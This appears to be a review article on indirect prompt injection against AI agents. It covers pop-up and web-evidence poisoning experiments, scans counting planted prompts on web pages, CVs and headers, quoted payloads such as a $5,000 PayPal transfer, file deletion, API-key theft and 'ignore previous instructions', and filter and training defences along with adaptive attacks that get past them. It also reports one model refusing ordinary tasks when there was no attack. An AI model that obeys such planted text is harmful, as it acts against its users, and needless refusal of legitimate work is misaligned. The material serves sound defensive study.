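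In the tests that produced that 86%, the pop-up's headline repeated the user's task, which an attacker would have to know. The table shows how often agents clicked when Zhang and colleagues changed the headline. They used GPT-4 Turbo on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and GPT-4o on VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks. Some agents received only a screenshot, and others also received number tags and the accessibility tree.

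| Headline of the pop-up | OSWorld, screenshot only (%) | OSWorld, with tags (%) | VisualWebArena, with tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's actual task | 93 | 92 | 62 |
| A guess from what is on the screen | 54 | 34 | 8 |
| A fake virus warning | 90 | 58 | 1 |

Hiding the user's task from advertisers and websites would therefore help, but it wouldn't have protected the screenshot agent from the virus warning. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups lowered the click rate by at most a quarter, and adding an "advertisement" label still left it above half in all three setups. These models are old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current agents. The effect of hiding the task is more likely to last, because any agent has less reason to click a pop-up unrelated to its task.

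### What the attacker does not control

On the web, the attacker also doesn't know which other pages the model will read. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by replacing some of the ten results an agent received for a question with pages promoting the attacker's product. They asked 13 models for recommendations on health, money, law and computers. An attack succeeded if the agent recommended the product, so success didn't require a tool call.

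| What the attacker planted | Success, average of 13 models (%) |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions on one page | 0.3 |
| Hidden false evidence on one page | 2.4 |
| One page posing as an official source | 14.2 |
| Three seemingly independent pages that agree | 24.8 |
| Three pages that cite one another | 37.2 |

Results varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the product, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31% of cases. But almost every model ignored hidden orders, and most were easier to persuade with false evidence. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) reached a similar result with ten agents. The agents had the most trouble recognising manipulation when sources appeared to agree. Prompting them to check their sources led to more checking but rarely to a corrected answer.

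An attacker can therefore influence which other pages appear alongside a planted page by publishing several pages. When Chen and colleagues tested seemingly independent pages on Gemini 3 Flash, the attack's success rate rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Extra copies of a single source made no difference, nor did moving three planted pages to the top, middle or bottom of the list of results. Order may matter more for computed prompts, which is why Wang and colleagues averaged over many orderings.

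The other seven results were genuine in these tests, but agents were often fooled anyway. In Zscaler's test, however, the genuine DeBank site kept every model from being fooled, probably because it directly contradicted the false site. An ordinary page about tax software, for example, doesn't mention that another product is fake. Agents could look for such contradictions and check whether sources that agree are independent, but this requires extra searches for every question.

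Planted pages can also persuade a model to recommend an action. Chen and colleagues used three planted pages to promote a skill that didn't exist, then asked models for help with ten tasks on the agent platform OpenClaw. GPT-5.4-mini gave the command to install the skill in all ten cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, but it also refused to give a useful answer to any of the ten tasks when there was no attack. A user who followed GPT-5.4-mini's advice would have run the install command themselves, so the attack would have shifted to the user route.

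## How common are planted prompts on the web, and do they work?

Planted prompts are rare on the open web, and models usually ignore the ones researchers have found. Most are jokes, notices to scrapers (programs that copy web pages in bulk) or crude experiments. But large scans look for familiar wording, so they reveal very little about obfuscated prompts.

### How many pages carry one

Khodayari and colleagues made the largest count of planted prompts. They searched an October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 known phrases and then checked the matches. The snapshot covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. Across the three sources, they confirmed 15,387 prompts on 11,722 pages.

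Only the Common Crawl figures can show how common the prompts are, because the researchers used the other two sources to find more examples. In Common Crawl, 9,676 of the 1.2 billion pages contained a prompt, or about one in 124,000. An agent that opened 100 random pages a day would come across one about every three and a half years.

Real agents don't open pages at random. The rate was lower among the 10,000 most popular sites and rose sharply beyond the 100,000th, so an agent that mostly visits well-known sites should encounter even fewer planted prompts. But an attacker who gets a page to rank highly for a particular search can considerably raise the risk for people who make that search.

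The rate is higher when counted by host. The prompts came from 2,042 hosts, or at most 82 per million hosts if all of them were in the Common Crawl snapshot. That is about ten times the rate for pages. The host rate is higher because a host counts as soon as one of its pages has a prompt. The average host in the snapshot had 48 pages, while the affected hosts had fewer than six affected pages each.

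Page counts and host counts can also differ widely for the same practice. Prompts telling models to cite a page as their source appeared on 541 pages but only two hosts, while prompts in a header named X-LLM appeared on 1,018 pages across 1,017 hosts. The page count better indicates how often an agent will encounter a prompt, while the host count is closer to the number of people who decided to plant one. However, a single hosting company or software package could be behind many hosts.

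The wording was repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues grouped the prompts into 363 templates, and 54 of these covered 95% of all cases. The most common appeared 3,504 times. Some prompts differed by only one word, such as "tiger" or "unicorn".

Mayur Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, also saw the same template on several sites and thinks it points to organised tools. The template could also have spread because people copy jokes and anti-scraping notices from one another. Khodayari and colleagues say their data doesn't show coordination.

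### What the prompts ask for

The table gives the main purposes. A prompt can have more than one, so the numbers add up to more than 15,387.

| Purpose | Prompts | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption, such as making the model output nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Data protection, such as forbidding training on the page | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Bot detection, such as asking AI readers to include a certain word | 3,096 | 245 |
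| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promotion of a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Data theft | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the host counts imply that at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts had prompts of both kinds. "Offensive" seems too strong a word for much of the disruption category, since many site owners are probably asking for nonsense to spoil their pages for scrapers. One prompt, for example, tells the model to return random numbers and then sets out terms for anyone who trains on the site's content.

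In this scan, 78% of the prompts were part of the site's own content, 20% were in third-party content on platforms, and only 1.4% came from user interactions. The scan found few signs of attackers planting prompts on other people's sites, although this is possible.

The 13 attempts at data theft were mostly simple. Nine were requests for the model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and four were requests for secrets such as API keys, which give a program access to a paid service. One request was for a copy of the model's prompt data by email, along with a limerick about cheese. Another 157 prompts contained destructive commands, such as commands to delete files or database tables, which could do serious damage if an agent with the right access obeyed them.

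About 70% of the prompts were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, and 87% were invisible to visitors, counting those hidden by tricks such as white text. Just over half were in HTTP headers, the information a server sends before the page. An agent that receives only a page's extracted text wouldn't receive them. Far fewer prompts would therefore reach a typical model than exist on the web.

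To find out how long the prompts last, the researchers looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained a prompt. This figure probably overstates how long prompts last, because the search missed any that site owners had removed before October 2025.

A later check suggests faster turnover. In January 2026, the researchers revisited pages with prompts in ordinary page elements and could not find 34% of those prompts. Some had been in job listings that had expired, and a few sites may have withheld the prompt from the researchers' automated browser.

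### How often models follow them

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the prompts work. They asked 13 models to summarise 100 of the pages where they had found prompts, each containing a different one. Each model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials, and the researchers read all the answers.

Eleven of the models were open-weight. The small ones were LFM-2 2.6B, Qwen3.5 0.8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The medium ones were Step-3.5-Flash, Mistral Small and three larger Qwen3.5 models. The large ones were gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B. The two closed models were GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini.

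The models followed the planted prompt in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The table shows the rate for each format. In the table, a snapshot is a structured outline of the page as the browser renders it, and the full response is everything the server sends, including the headers.

| What the model received | Followed the prompt (%) | Produced no usable answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| HTML | 1.1 | 20.3 |
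| Snapshot | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Full response | 0.2 | 25.8 |

The small models followed the prompt in 8.0% of plain-text trials, and the other groups did so in 2.4 to 3.4%. GPT-5.4 and Seed 2.0 Mini together followed it in 5 of their 800 trials across all formats.

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to clues that plain text lacks, such as whether a sentence is in an invisible element. They also warn that the rates for HTML and full responses are low partly because these formats were often too long for a model to process. Excluding those failed trials raises the rates to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for full responses, still well below the rate for plain text.

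The test may understate the risk of plain text. Converting a page to plain text normally removes its headers and comments, along with any prompts in them, so some of the plain-text trials may have contained no prompt. If so, models followed the prompts they did receive more than 3.9% of the time.

For developers, the snapshot looks like the best compromise. Models followed planted prompts in it as rarely as in HTML, and it was usually short enough to process. Changing the format is also easier than changing the model, although models still followed some planted prompts even in the best format.

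Following a planted prompt did not always cause serious harm. In some cases the model only switched to German or adopted a different style. The closed models pointed out a planted prompt in 25% of trials and the small ones in 5%, but in six trials a model recognised the prompt and followed it anyway.

These rates are a poor guide to what an agent with tools would do. The models had only one task and couldn't send an email or delete a file, so the test could not measure whether a changed summary would lead to a harmful action. Most of the prompts ordered the model to drop its task, which is easy to recognise as an attack. In Zscaler's test, where the page presented a payment as a normal step in installing software, 4 of 26 models paid.

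The researchers removed duplicates before sampling, so a prompt that appears once on the web counted as much as one that appears thousands of times. The 3.9% success rate is therefore an average over different wordings. If the most common templates work better or worse than the rest, the success rate across all planted prompts would differ from 3.9%.

### Google's scan

In April 2026, Google published a scan of several monthly Common Crawl snapshots, each containing 2 to 3 billion pages. The researchers searched for phrases common in planted prompts, used Google's Gemini model to check whether each match fitted the rest of the page, and then reviewed the results by hand.

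The second step was necessary because most matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. Security researchers also write instructions for AI readers. For example, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, began its article on planted prompts with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands quoted below. A simple phrase search could easily mistake such an article for an attack.

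Most of the rest were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away. Some authors only wanted AI summaries to include useful context. One of the nastier deterrents sent AI agents to a page that never finishes loading, presumably to waste the scraper's time and money.

Google found a small number of attempts to steal data, and these looked less sophisticated than the promotional prompts. Its example is a website author running an experiment. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. Several sites contained instructions for the agent to delete all the files on the user's machine, which Google considers unlikely to work. Khodayari and colleagues also found few attempts at theft and many crude instructions.

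The finding that attracted most attention was a 32% rise in malicious prompts between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the counts behind this percentage. A rise from 25 to 33 prompts could easily be chance or the work of one person with several websites, while a rise from 2,500 to 3,300 would be a real change. Google is probably right that interest is growing, since agents are becoming more useful targets, but the percentage alone is weak evidence for it.

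### What the security companies found

Articles by Forcepoint and Unit 42 describe individual pages in more detail. The companies behind them sell protection against planted prompts and advertise it in the articles, so they have a reason to present ambiguous cases as attacks.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten cases from live web pages that Forcepoint found by searching for four phrases. One contains instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, another to delete what may be a backup folder, and a third to hand over an API key. But the third also mentions a "flag", the usual term for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle, so it may be part of a game.

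Others are hard to see as attacks. One author tells AI systems not to answer questions about his page and to write a poem about corn instead. Another asks for summaries to credit him by name and mention cows. The prompt Sewani calls the most technically sophisticated is meant to make a model refuse to continue. Its author labelled it "AI funnies" in the page's code. Sewani suspects the label is a disguise, but it could just as well be accurate.

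Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes a more convincing case. A scam page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI system that the advertisement had already passed review. The page's author hid them using methods including invisible text, encoded text and several languages, and labelled the methods in the code. Even if an advertising platform's software removed most of the attempts, one might still get through.

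The page's creator had a financial motive and targeted a particular kind of AI system, unlike the creators of most planted prompts. Even so, Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such a prompt fooling an ad checker that a company uses.

Unit 42 describes twelve other cases. One page tried to make agents buy a pair of running shoes, a fake betting site claimed to be the only official one, and a spa wanted only positive reviews. Several are pranks or notices to scrapers, much like those in the larger scans.

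The reports also overlap, so adding up their cases would count some twice. The $5,000 request appears in both Forcepoint's and Unit 42's collections, and a prompt telling models to print the word "cabbage" five million times appears in both Unit 42's report and the study by Khodayari and colleagues.

Unit 42 reports what share of its prompts belonged to each type, but not how many it found in total. Those shares differ greatly from Khodayari and colleagues' results. Data destruction was the aim in 14.2% of Unit 42's cases, while destructive commands made up about 1% of Khodayari and colleagues' larger collection. Visible text was the delivery method in 37.8% of Unit 42's cases, while Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 1.5% of their prompts as visible.

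The most likely explanation is that the two groups looked in different places. Unit 42 used data from its company's monitoring, which probably contains more suspicious pages than a general archive. Half of the larger collection also came from headers, which visitors never see. Unit 42's shares may be fairly accurate for the pages its systems examine, but they don't describe the web as a whole.

According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. A few months later, Zscaler reported the two campaigns it had found.

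### Later counts

In October 2026, Sarah Andrews of Signals Corps, which sells security for agents, published *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, a scan of 217 million server responses. The scan found 7,959 sites with headers addressed to AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts. According to ilSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI*, one header instructed models to answer "meow". Another, from a research project that sets traps for agents, instructed them to run a legitimate security tool.

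Khodayari and colleagues had found prompts in the headers of about 1,640 hosts a year earlier. The two groups used different samples, and probably different definitions of an injection, so the drop to 30 doesn't show that site owners have stopped planting prompts. Thousands of headers tell AI systems not to use a site's content, and classifying these as attacks or as mere requests can change the count enormously.

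A week later, Signals Corps reported on llms.txt files, which site owners can use to give guidance to AI systems. It found two injection attempts among 113,457 sites. That is surprisingly few, because files meant for AI systems seem an obvious place to plant a prompt.

Planted prompts are much more common where people have a clear reason to use them. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, reports that about 1% of 196,682 CVs contained hidden prompts. That is more than a thousand times the rate for web pages. Walsh also mentions 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts.

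A job applicant can guess that software will read their CV, knows what kind of decision it will be used for, and benefits directly if the result is favourable. The owner of an ordinary web page rarely knows any of this. A low average rate of planted prompts across the web is therefore little reassurance to a company that uses AI to choose between applicants or products. Microsoft's count of 31 companies using prefilled links to influence assistants fits the same pattern.

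### What a search for phrases misses

A scan for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" will miss a prompt with no readable words. *Imprompter*, for example, excluded every English word from its obfuscated prompts. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that they may miss obfuscated prompts and call their count a lower bound.

How much a scan says about such prompts depends on its chance of finding one. Suppose the web contains $n$ obfuscated prompts and a scan detects each with probability $d$. The probability that it finds none is

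$$P(\text{none found}) = (1-d)^n$$

If $d$ were 1% and there were 500 such prompts, the probability of finding none would be less than 1%, so finding none would be good evidence that there are fewer than 500. If $d$ is zero, the scan finds none however many there are, so the result gives no information about $n$. For a phrase search, $d$ is very close to zero. Searching ten billion pages instead of one billion would not help, because the larger scan would miss the same kinds of prompts.

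Obfuscated prompts are probably rare on web pages, because site owners can hide plain English from visitors instead. Visitors cannot see 87% of the prompts, which suggests that site owners already do this. This reasoning doesn't apply to prompts that users run themselves.

The scans also missed many of the places where users would find such a prompt. Google's scan excluded most social media and any site that requires a login or blocks crawlers. The study by Khodayari and colleagues has much the same gap because it relied mainly on Common Crawl. Neither study would include a prompt shared on social media, in a private group, by email or in a private document.

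An attacker could also set up a website to show the prompt only to a particular company's agent and give everyone else, including Common Crawl, a harmless page. Khodayari and colleagues point out that their method would not detect this. Serious attackers are the most likely to do it, so the collection probably overrepresents pranks relative to real attacks.

The scans would also miss some readable attacks, such as the pages of false evidence that Chen and colleagues used to promote a product, because such pages don't need to address an AI system or mention its instructions. This kind of manipulation still works on many current models, which are best at resisting the kind that the scans count.

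Researchers could partly avoid the problem by searching for hiding places instead of wording. Khodayari and colleagues suggest looking for invisible text and unusual headers, which would work in any language and could reveal a computed prompt in a page's code. But many websites hide text for ordinary reasons, such as menus that open on a click, so someone would have to sort through a lot of harmless results. This kind of search would also miss prompts displayed openly for people to copy.

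Another approach would be to give a sandboxed agent invented personal data and web pages to read, then watch what it tries to send. This could catch prompts that no person can read. However, the agent would have to run on a model similar enough to the one the attacker targeted, or the prompt might do nothing. Researchers would also have to choose the pages carefully, because even readable prompts are so rare that a random sample of 100,000 pages would contain fewer than one on average. Prompt marketplaces and sharing sites would be a better place to start, because an attacker who relies on users to run a prompt needs them to find it there.

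## Can a filter catch the prompt before the model reads it?

A filter checks each text before it reaches the model and either blocks it or lets it through. It doesn't require information about who wrote the text, so it can check a user's own message as well as a web page. That makes it one of the few defences that could help Alice.

### Measuring how surprising a text is

The simplest filter uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens, it is

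$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, each token was as hard for the model to predict as a choice among ten equally likely ones. Suppose the four tokens of an ordinary phrase have probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is 0.001, so the phrase's perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.001, or about 5.6. Four unrelated symbols with a probability of 0.0001 each would have a perplexity of 10,000.

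*Imprompter* reports perplexities from 1,905 to 56,927 for twelve computed text prompts, measured with Llama 3.1 70B. The prompt that worked in all 25 conversations on LeChat scored 7,489. Ordinary text scores under 10 on the same model. The researchers' hand-written instructions scored 110 to 616, probably because they include web addresses and formatting that are hard to predict. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would have stopped all the computed prompts but none of the hand-written ones, and a threshold of 100 would have stopped both kinds.

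In an early test, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, 2023) tried a perplexity filter on jailbreak strings computed with the search method of Zou and colleagues. On five open models, at most 1% of the strings got past the filter.

But those strings came from a search that didn't account for perplexity, and Fu and colleagues wanted high perplexity as a sign of obfuscation. Neither result shows what happens when an attacker tries to keep perplexity low.

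### Where the score misleads

Fu and colleagues doubted that such a filter would be reliable, partly because harmless prompts tuned by a machine can also score high. This seems a minor problem, since few people use such prompts and the software could ask them to confirm. A bigger problem is that some more common kinds of text are also hard to predict, including serial numbers, some program code, and languages that the scoring model saw little of in training. The filter that Jain and colleagues tested flagged 3 to 11% of ordinary instructions, depending on which model computed the score.

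The other reason is that a misleading prompt can be fluent. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 fluently written jailbreak attempts. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's researchers set a filter to flag 1% of harmless texts. Their best attack on Gemini 2.0 still succeeded more than 90% of the time, although they hadn't tuned it to get past the filter. Two of their three attack methods write ordinary sentences, which the filter scores like any others.

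An attacker computing a prompt can add perplexity to the loss, so that the search favours tokens that are both effective and unsurprising. Jain and colleagues tried this in 2023, but their search failed to find prompts that were both. Newer methods can find them, at least for jailbreaks. AutoDAN, for example, builds its string from left to right and chooses each token partly for readability. It is unclear whether a search could also find a readable prompt that produces an exact tool call and hides its purpose from a person.

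The filter looks more useful when users run the prompt than when agents do, because it pushes attackers towards natural language, which helps the defender only if a person reads the prompt.

Long pages cause another problem, because perplexity is an average over all the tokens. Replacing 40 tokens of a 2,000-token page with a string whose perplexity is 10,000 raises the page's perplexity only from 8 to about 9.2, which still looks like ordinary text.

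The usual solution is to score the text in short windows. With 40-token windows, the string stands out even if it is split evenly between two of them, because each would score about 280. With 400-token windows, the score would be only about 16. But short windows give a filter many more chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless window has a 0.1% chance of raising one, and the windows are independent, a page with 50 windows has a nearly 5% chance of raising at least one.

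Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, tested windowed filters on 1,012 jailbreak prompts from five search methods and 1,012 harmless prompts. They chose harmless prompts with the same spread of perplexities as the most fluent attacks, so a score for the whole prompt could do little better than guessing. The best windowed filters scored 0.77 to 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Windows of 20 tokens did worse than shorter ones. On Llama 2 7B, 34 to 45% of the prompts the windowed filters flagged were harmless.

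They reduced this to 20% by replacing windows with a running total, which grows while the model is more uncertain than usual about the next token and falls when the text becomes predictable again. A long stretch of slightly odd text can then raise an alarm even if no short piece of it would. They tested only strings added to the end of a user's message and left web pages to future work.

### Detectors that look for attacks

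Perplexity measures only how unusual a text is, but a classifier trained on labelled examples can also recognise fluent attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes three such classifiers, PromptGuard, PIGuard and a detector from the company Protect AI, as small language models fine-tuned on known attack prompts and harmless ones. Such a model is fast enough to check everything an agent reads.

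A developer can instead use a second, larger language model to check whether a text contains instructions that don't belong there. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, gives PromptArmor as an example. The second model can use the meaning of the text and may explain its verdict, but every check requires an extra model call. The second model also processes the attacker's text, so a prompt might manipulate it too.

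DataSentinel tests how a text affects a model. It instructs a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows, then adds the suspicious text. If the model repeats the key, DataSentinel treats the text as safe. If it doesn't, something in the text has probably stopped it from following the instruction. In principle, this could catch an obfuscated prompt that no person or classifier would recognise. But the prompt has to affect the detector model, and a prompt computed for another model might not.

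Newer detectors use the agent's activations, the numbers its model computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input right after the model processes a web page or email and before the agent acts. It adds little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. Anthropic runs such probes on tool outputs in many of its products, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026).

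### What they catch and what they cost

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) compared three of these detectors on AgentDojo. It tested each of five attacks on 420 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task, and also included 97 tasks with no attack. The table gives the results for an agent running on Qwen3-4B. When the agent had no filter, ChatInject succeeded more often than the other four attacks.

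| Filter | Attack succeeded, average of five (%) | User's task finished, average of five (%) | Attack succeeded, ChatInject (%) | User's task finished, ChatInject (%) | User's task finished, no attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 44.5 | 46.2 | 31.9 | 61.9 |
| PromptGuard | 10.3 | 25.5 | 0.2 | 16.2 | 63.9 |
| PIGuard | 3.3 | 33.8 | 1.4 | 31.0 | 63.9 |
| DataSentinel | 23.4 | 36.1 | 30.2 | 25.0 | 57.7 |

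PromptGuard stopped almost every ChatInject attack, but the agent then finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks, about half as many as with no filter. He et al. explain that these filters discard the whole item they flag. If the attacker's text is in an email the user asked about, the agent loses the email too. PIGuard also stopped nearly all of the ChatInject attacks, but it barely affected users' tasks.

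An attacker could also exploit these losses by posting an obvious injection in the comments on a competitor's page, so that the filter removes the page and agents ignore it. Filters could avoid this by removing only the suspicious passage, but few defences are that precise. Of the 41 defence papers in the survey by Wang, Li and colleagues, 6 describe defences that work at the level of a passage or a single token.

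PromptGuard's average hides large differences between attacks. It stopped two of the five completely, but two others still succeeded 20% and 31% of the time, compared with 27% and 42% without it. When there was no attack, PromptGuard didn't reduce the share of tasks the agent finished on Qwen3-4B, but on Llama 3.1 8B all three filters did, from 40% to between 32 and 35%. That loss would affect every user, including the vast majority who are not under attack. He and colleagues ran the comparison to support their own training method, so there is reason for some caution about how well they set up the competing methods.

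Detectors can also learn to rely on cues other than the content of an attack. Kale and Vishwanath trained probes in the standard way on six open models, then tested them on harmless cases that resembled the attacks. When they removed the injection and left the rest of the conversation the same, the probes still flagged a median of 80% of cases across the six models. The probes had partly learned where in a conversation AgentDojo's injections tend to appear. A classifier that used only seven numbers about position and length scored 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test.

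Adding matched harmless examples to the training data greatly reduced false alarms. The false alarm rate fell from 80% to 17% on the conversations without an injection, from 98% to 11% on harmless notices formatted like an attack, and from 90% to 33% on ordinary requests to people, such as to bring a laptop to a workshop. With a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs, the improved probes caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In applications not included in their training data, they caught 82%.

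A detector for email agents also did worse on unfamiliar data. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), a detector trained on one dataset had an F1 score of 0.453 on another, compared with 0.738 for a detector trained on that second dataset. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. A company that installs a ready-made detector should therefore test it on its own traffic before relying on the published figures.

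### Why most alarms would be false

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare attacks are. If a share $\pi$ of all texts contain a planted prompt, and a filter catches a share $d$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are correct} = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this to a filter that catches 95% of planted prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts. It uses the rates of planted prompts from the large scans, about one in 124,000 web pages and one in 100 CVs.

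| | 10 million web pages | 10,000 CVs |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a planted prompt | 81 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 77 | 95 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100,000 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.08% | 49% |

On web pages, about one in 1,300 alarms would be for a real planted prompt, and that prompt would probably be a joke or a notice to scrapers. Anyone reviewing these alarms would soon stop paying attention. The same filter would be quite useful to an employer, because about half of the CVs it flagged would contain a hidden prompt.

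For half of the alarms on web pages to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 130,000. Most tests are far too small to measure a rate that low. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which grew out of a public contest to attack an email assistant, a text classifier raised no false alarms on 1,000 real business emails. But a filter that wrongly flags 3 in 1,000 legitimate emails on average would have about a 5% chance of the same result.

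The other detectors in that test each wrongly flagged between 4.0 and 5.7% of the emails, and blocking an email whenever any detector flagged it wrongly blocked 10%. If their mistakes had been independent, the total would have been about 14%, so the detectors often wrongly flagged the same emails. Because of this overlap, blocking only the emails that two detectors both flag reduces false alarms by less than multiplying their error rates would predict. It also lets an attack through if it gets past either detector.

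Developers can make false alarms less disruptive even if they can't make them rare. Kale and Vishwanath describe systems in which a fast filter sends suspicious items to a slower model instead of blocking them. The slower model takes about a second per item, so a false alarm from the filter adds only that delay. Developers can also let the agent read a flagged page but require the user's approval before it sends anything out.

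### Cleaning the text

Cleaning changes every text slightly instead of blocking any, so it causes no false alarms. Besides removing hidden text and invisible characters, software can replace unusual variants of letters with ordinary ones. This matters mostly for filters, because an attacker may use lookalike letters to disguise a telltale phrase. The filter should run after the cleaning, so that it checks exactly the text the model will receive.

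Cleaning would stop many of the planted prompts found on the web, but it would not remove the visible symbols in the *Imprompter* prompts. Removing characters from any alphabet that the page's main language doesn't use would probably break many of those prompts, but it would also remove legitimate text from a language course or a page of foreign names.

A more thorough method is to have another model paraphrase the text. A computed string depends on its exact tokens, so rewording should destroy it while preserving the meaning of ordinary text. Jain and colleagues found that paraphrasing cut the success rate of computed jailbreaks on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no attack string. It also made the model's answers to harmless requests about 10% worse. They also tried a milder version that splits words into smaller tokens, such as "study" and "ing" for "studying", which weakened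 the attack on two models but not on a third.

Paraphrasing works less well on readable attacks, because a good paraphrase preserves the false instruction. It was only marginally successful in the tests on Gemini. The paraphrasing model can also be attacked. Jain and colleagues used access to its weights to compute a string that made it reproduce a ten-token attack string exactly.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

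Most of these figures come from static tests, in which researchers run a fixed set of attacks written without the filter in mind. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the defence and designs or tunes the attack to get past it. A static test takes little effort to run and repeat, but it mainly shows whether a filter detects attacks like those already in circulation.

The February 2026 survey by Wang, Li and colleagues found that research on attacks has moved ahead of research on defences. Of 37 papers on attacks, 14 use optimisation, in which a program searches for an effective prompt. Researchers still test defences mostly against fixed, hand-written templates. A filter can therefore have excellent published results without having been tested on an optimised prompt.

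In 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran adaptive attacks on twelve published defences. Most of the twelve had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Among the filters, the success rate was above 90% against PromptGuard, Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard. The attacks also got past DataSentinel in every case.

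PIGuard's 71% is far higher than the 3.3% in He and colleagues' static test. The models and tasks differed, so not all of the gap is due to adaptation, but it is too large to ignore. Nasr and colleagues made assumptions that favoured the attacker. They set no tight limit on computing, and their automated attack on the detectors could use each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see for a company's private filter. But more than 500 people also attacked the defences in a contest, often with little feedback. In a selected set of scenarios, they collectively succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

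Tuning an attack to a defence doesn't always help. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences against three attack methods, and the adaptive version of the attack did worse than the original in eight of the 24 combinations, perhaps because the defended model was a poor guide for the attack's search. They therefore recommend testing with both versions.

Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth using against unsophisticated attacks, which include most of the planted prompts found so far. A prompt like Alice's is more likely to get past a detector, because its author can download an open one such as PromptGuard and test the prompt against it before publishing.

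## Can a model be trained to ignore planted instructions?

Developers try to stop planted prompts that get past the filters by training the model to treat outside text as material to work on and never as orders. By 2026 this training had made planted prompts much less effective on the best models, but most of the evidence is about readable prompts that arrive through web pages, emails and tools.

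### Marking and ranking

The simplest method, spotlighting, needs no training. It puts marks, such as special delimiters, around outside content so the model can tell it apart from the user's request. A related method, sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the content.

He and colleagues tried spotlighting and sandwiching on Qwen3-4B with the five fixed attacks they had used on filters. Spotlighting lowered the average success rate only from 33% to 29%, and sandwiching lowered it to 17%. Spotlighting made almost no difference to ChatInject, which imitates the markers that chat software puts between speakers. Marks made of text have this weakness because an attacker can write them too. Adaptive attacks succeed even more often. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists a 99% success rate for Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro with spotlighting.

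Developers can train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source, as in OpenAI's chain of command. OpenAI trained its open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B this way, but the five fixed attacks still succeeded against it 47% of the time. A genetic search, which keeps a pool of injections and has a language model write variations on the best ones, hijacked the model on 37 of 40 tasks within 248 attempts per task. Because He and colleagues had no version of the model without the ranking, their test can't show how much the ranking helped. But the model didn't reliably apply the ranking to what its tools returned.

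### Separate channels for instructions and data

StruQ, a method from 2025, gives untrusted data its own type of message, separate from the user's. The software that assembles the model's input prevents anything in the data from ending that message and starting a new one, so text that imitates the start of a user's message is still treated as data. The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples with planted instructions, so that it learns to ignore them and answer the user.

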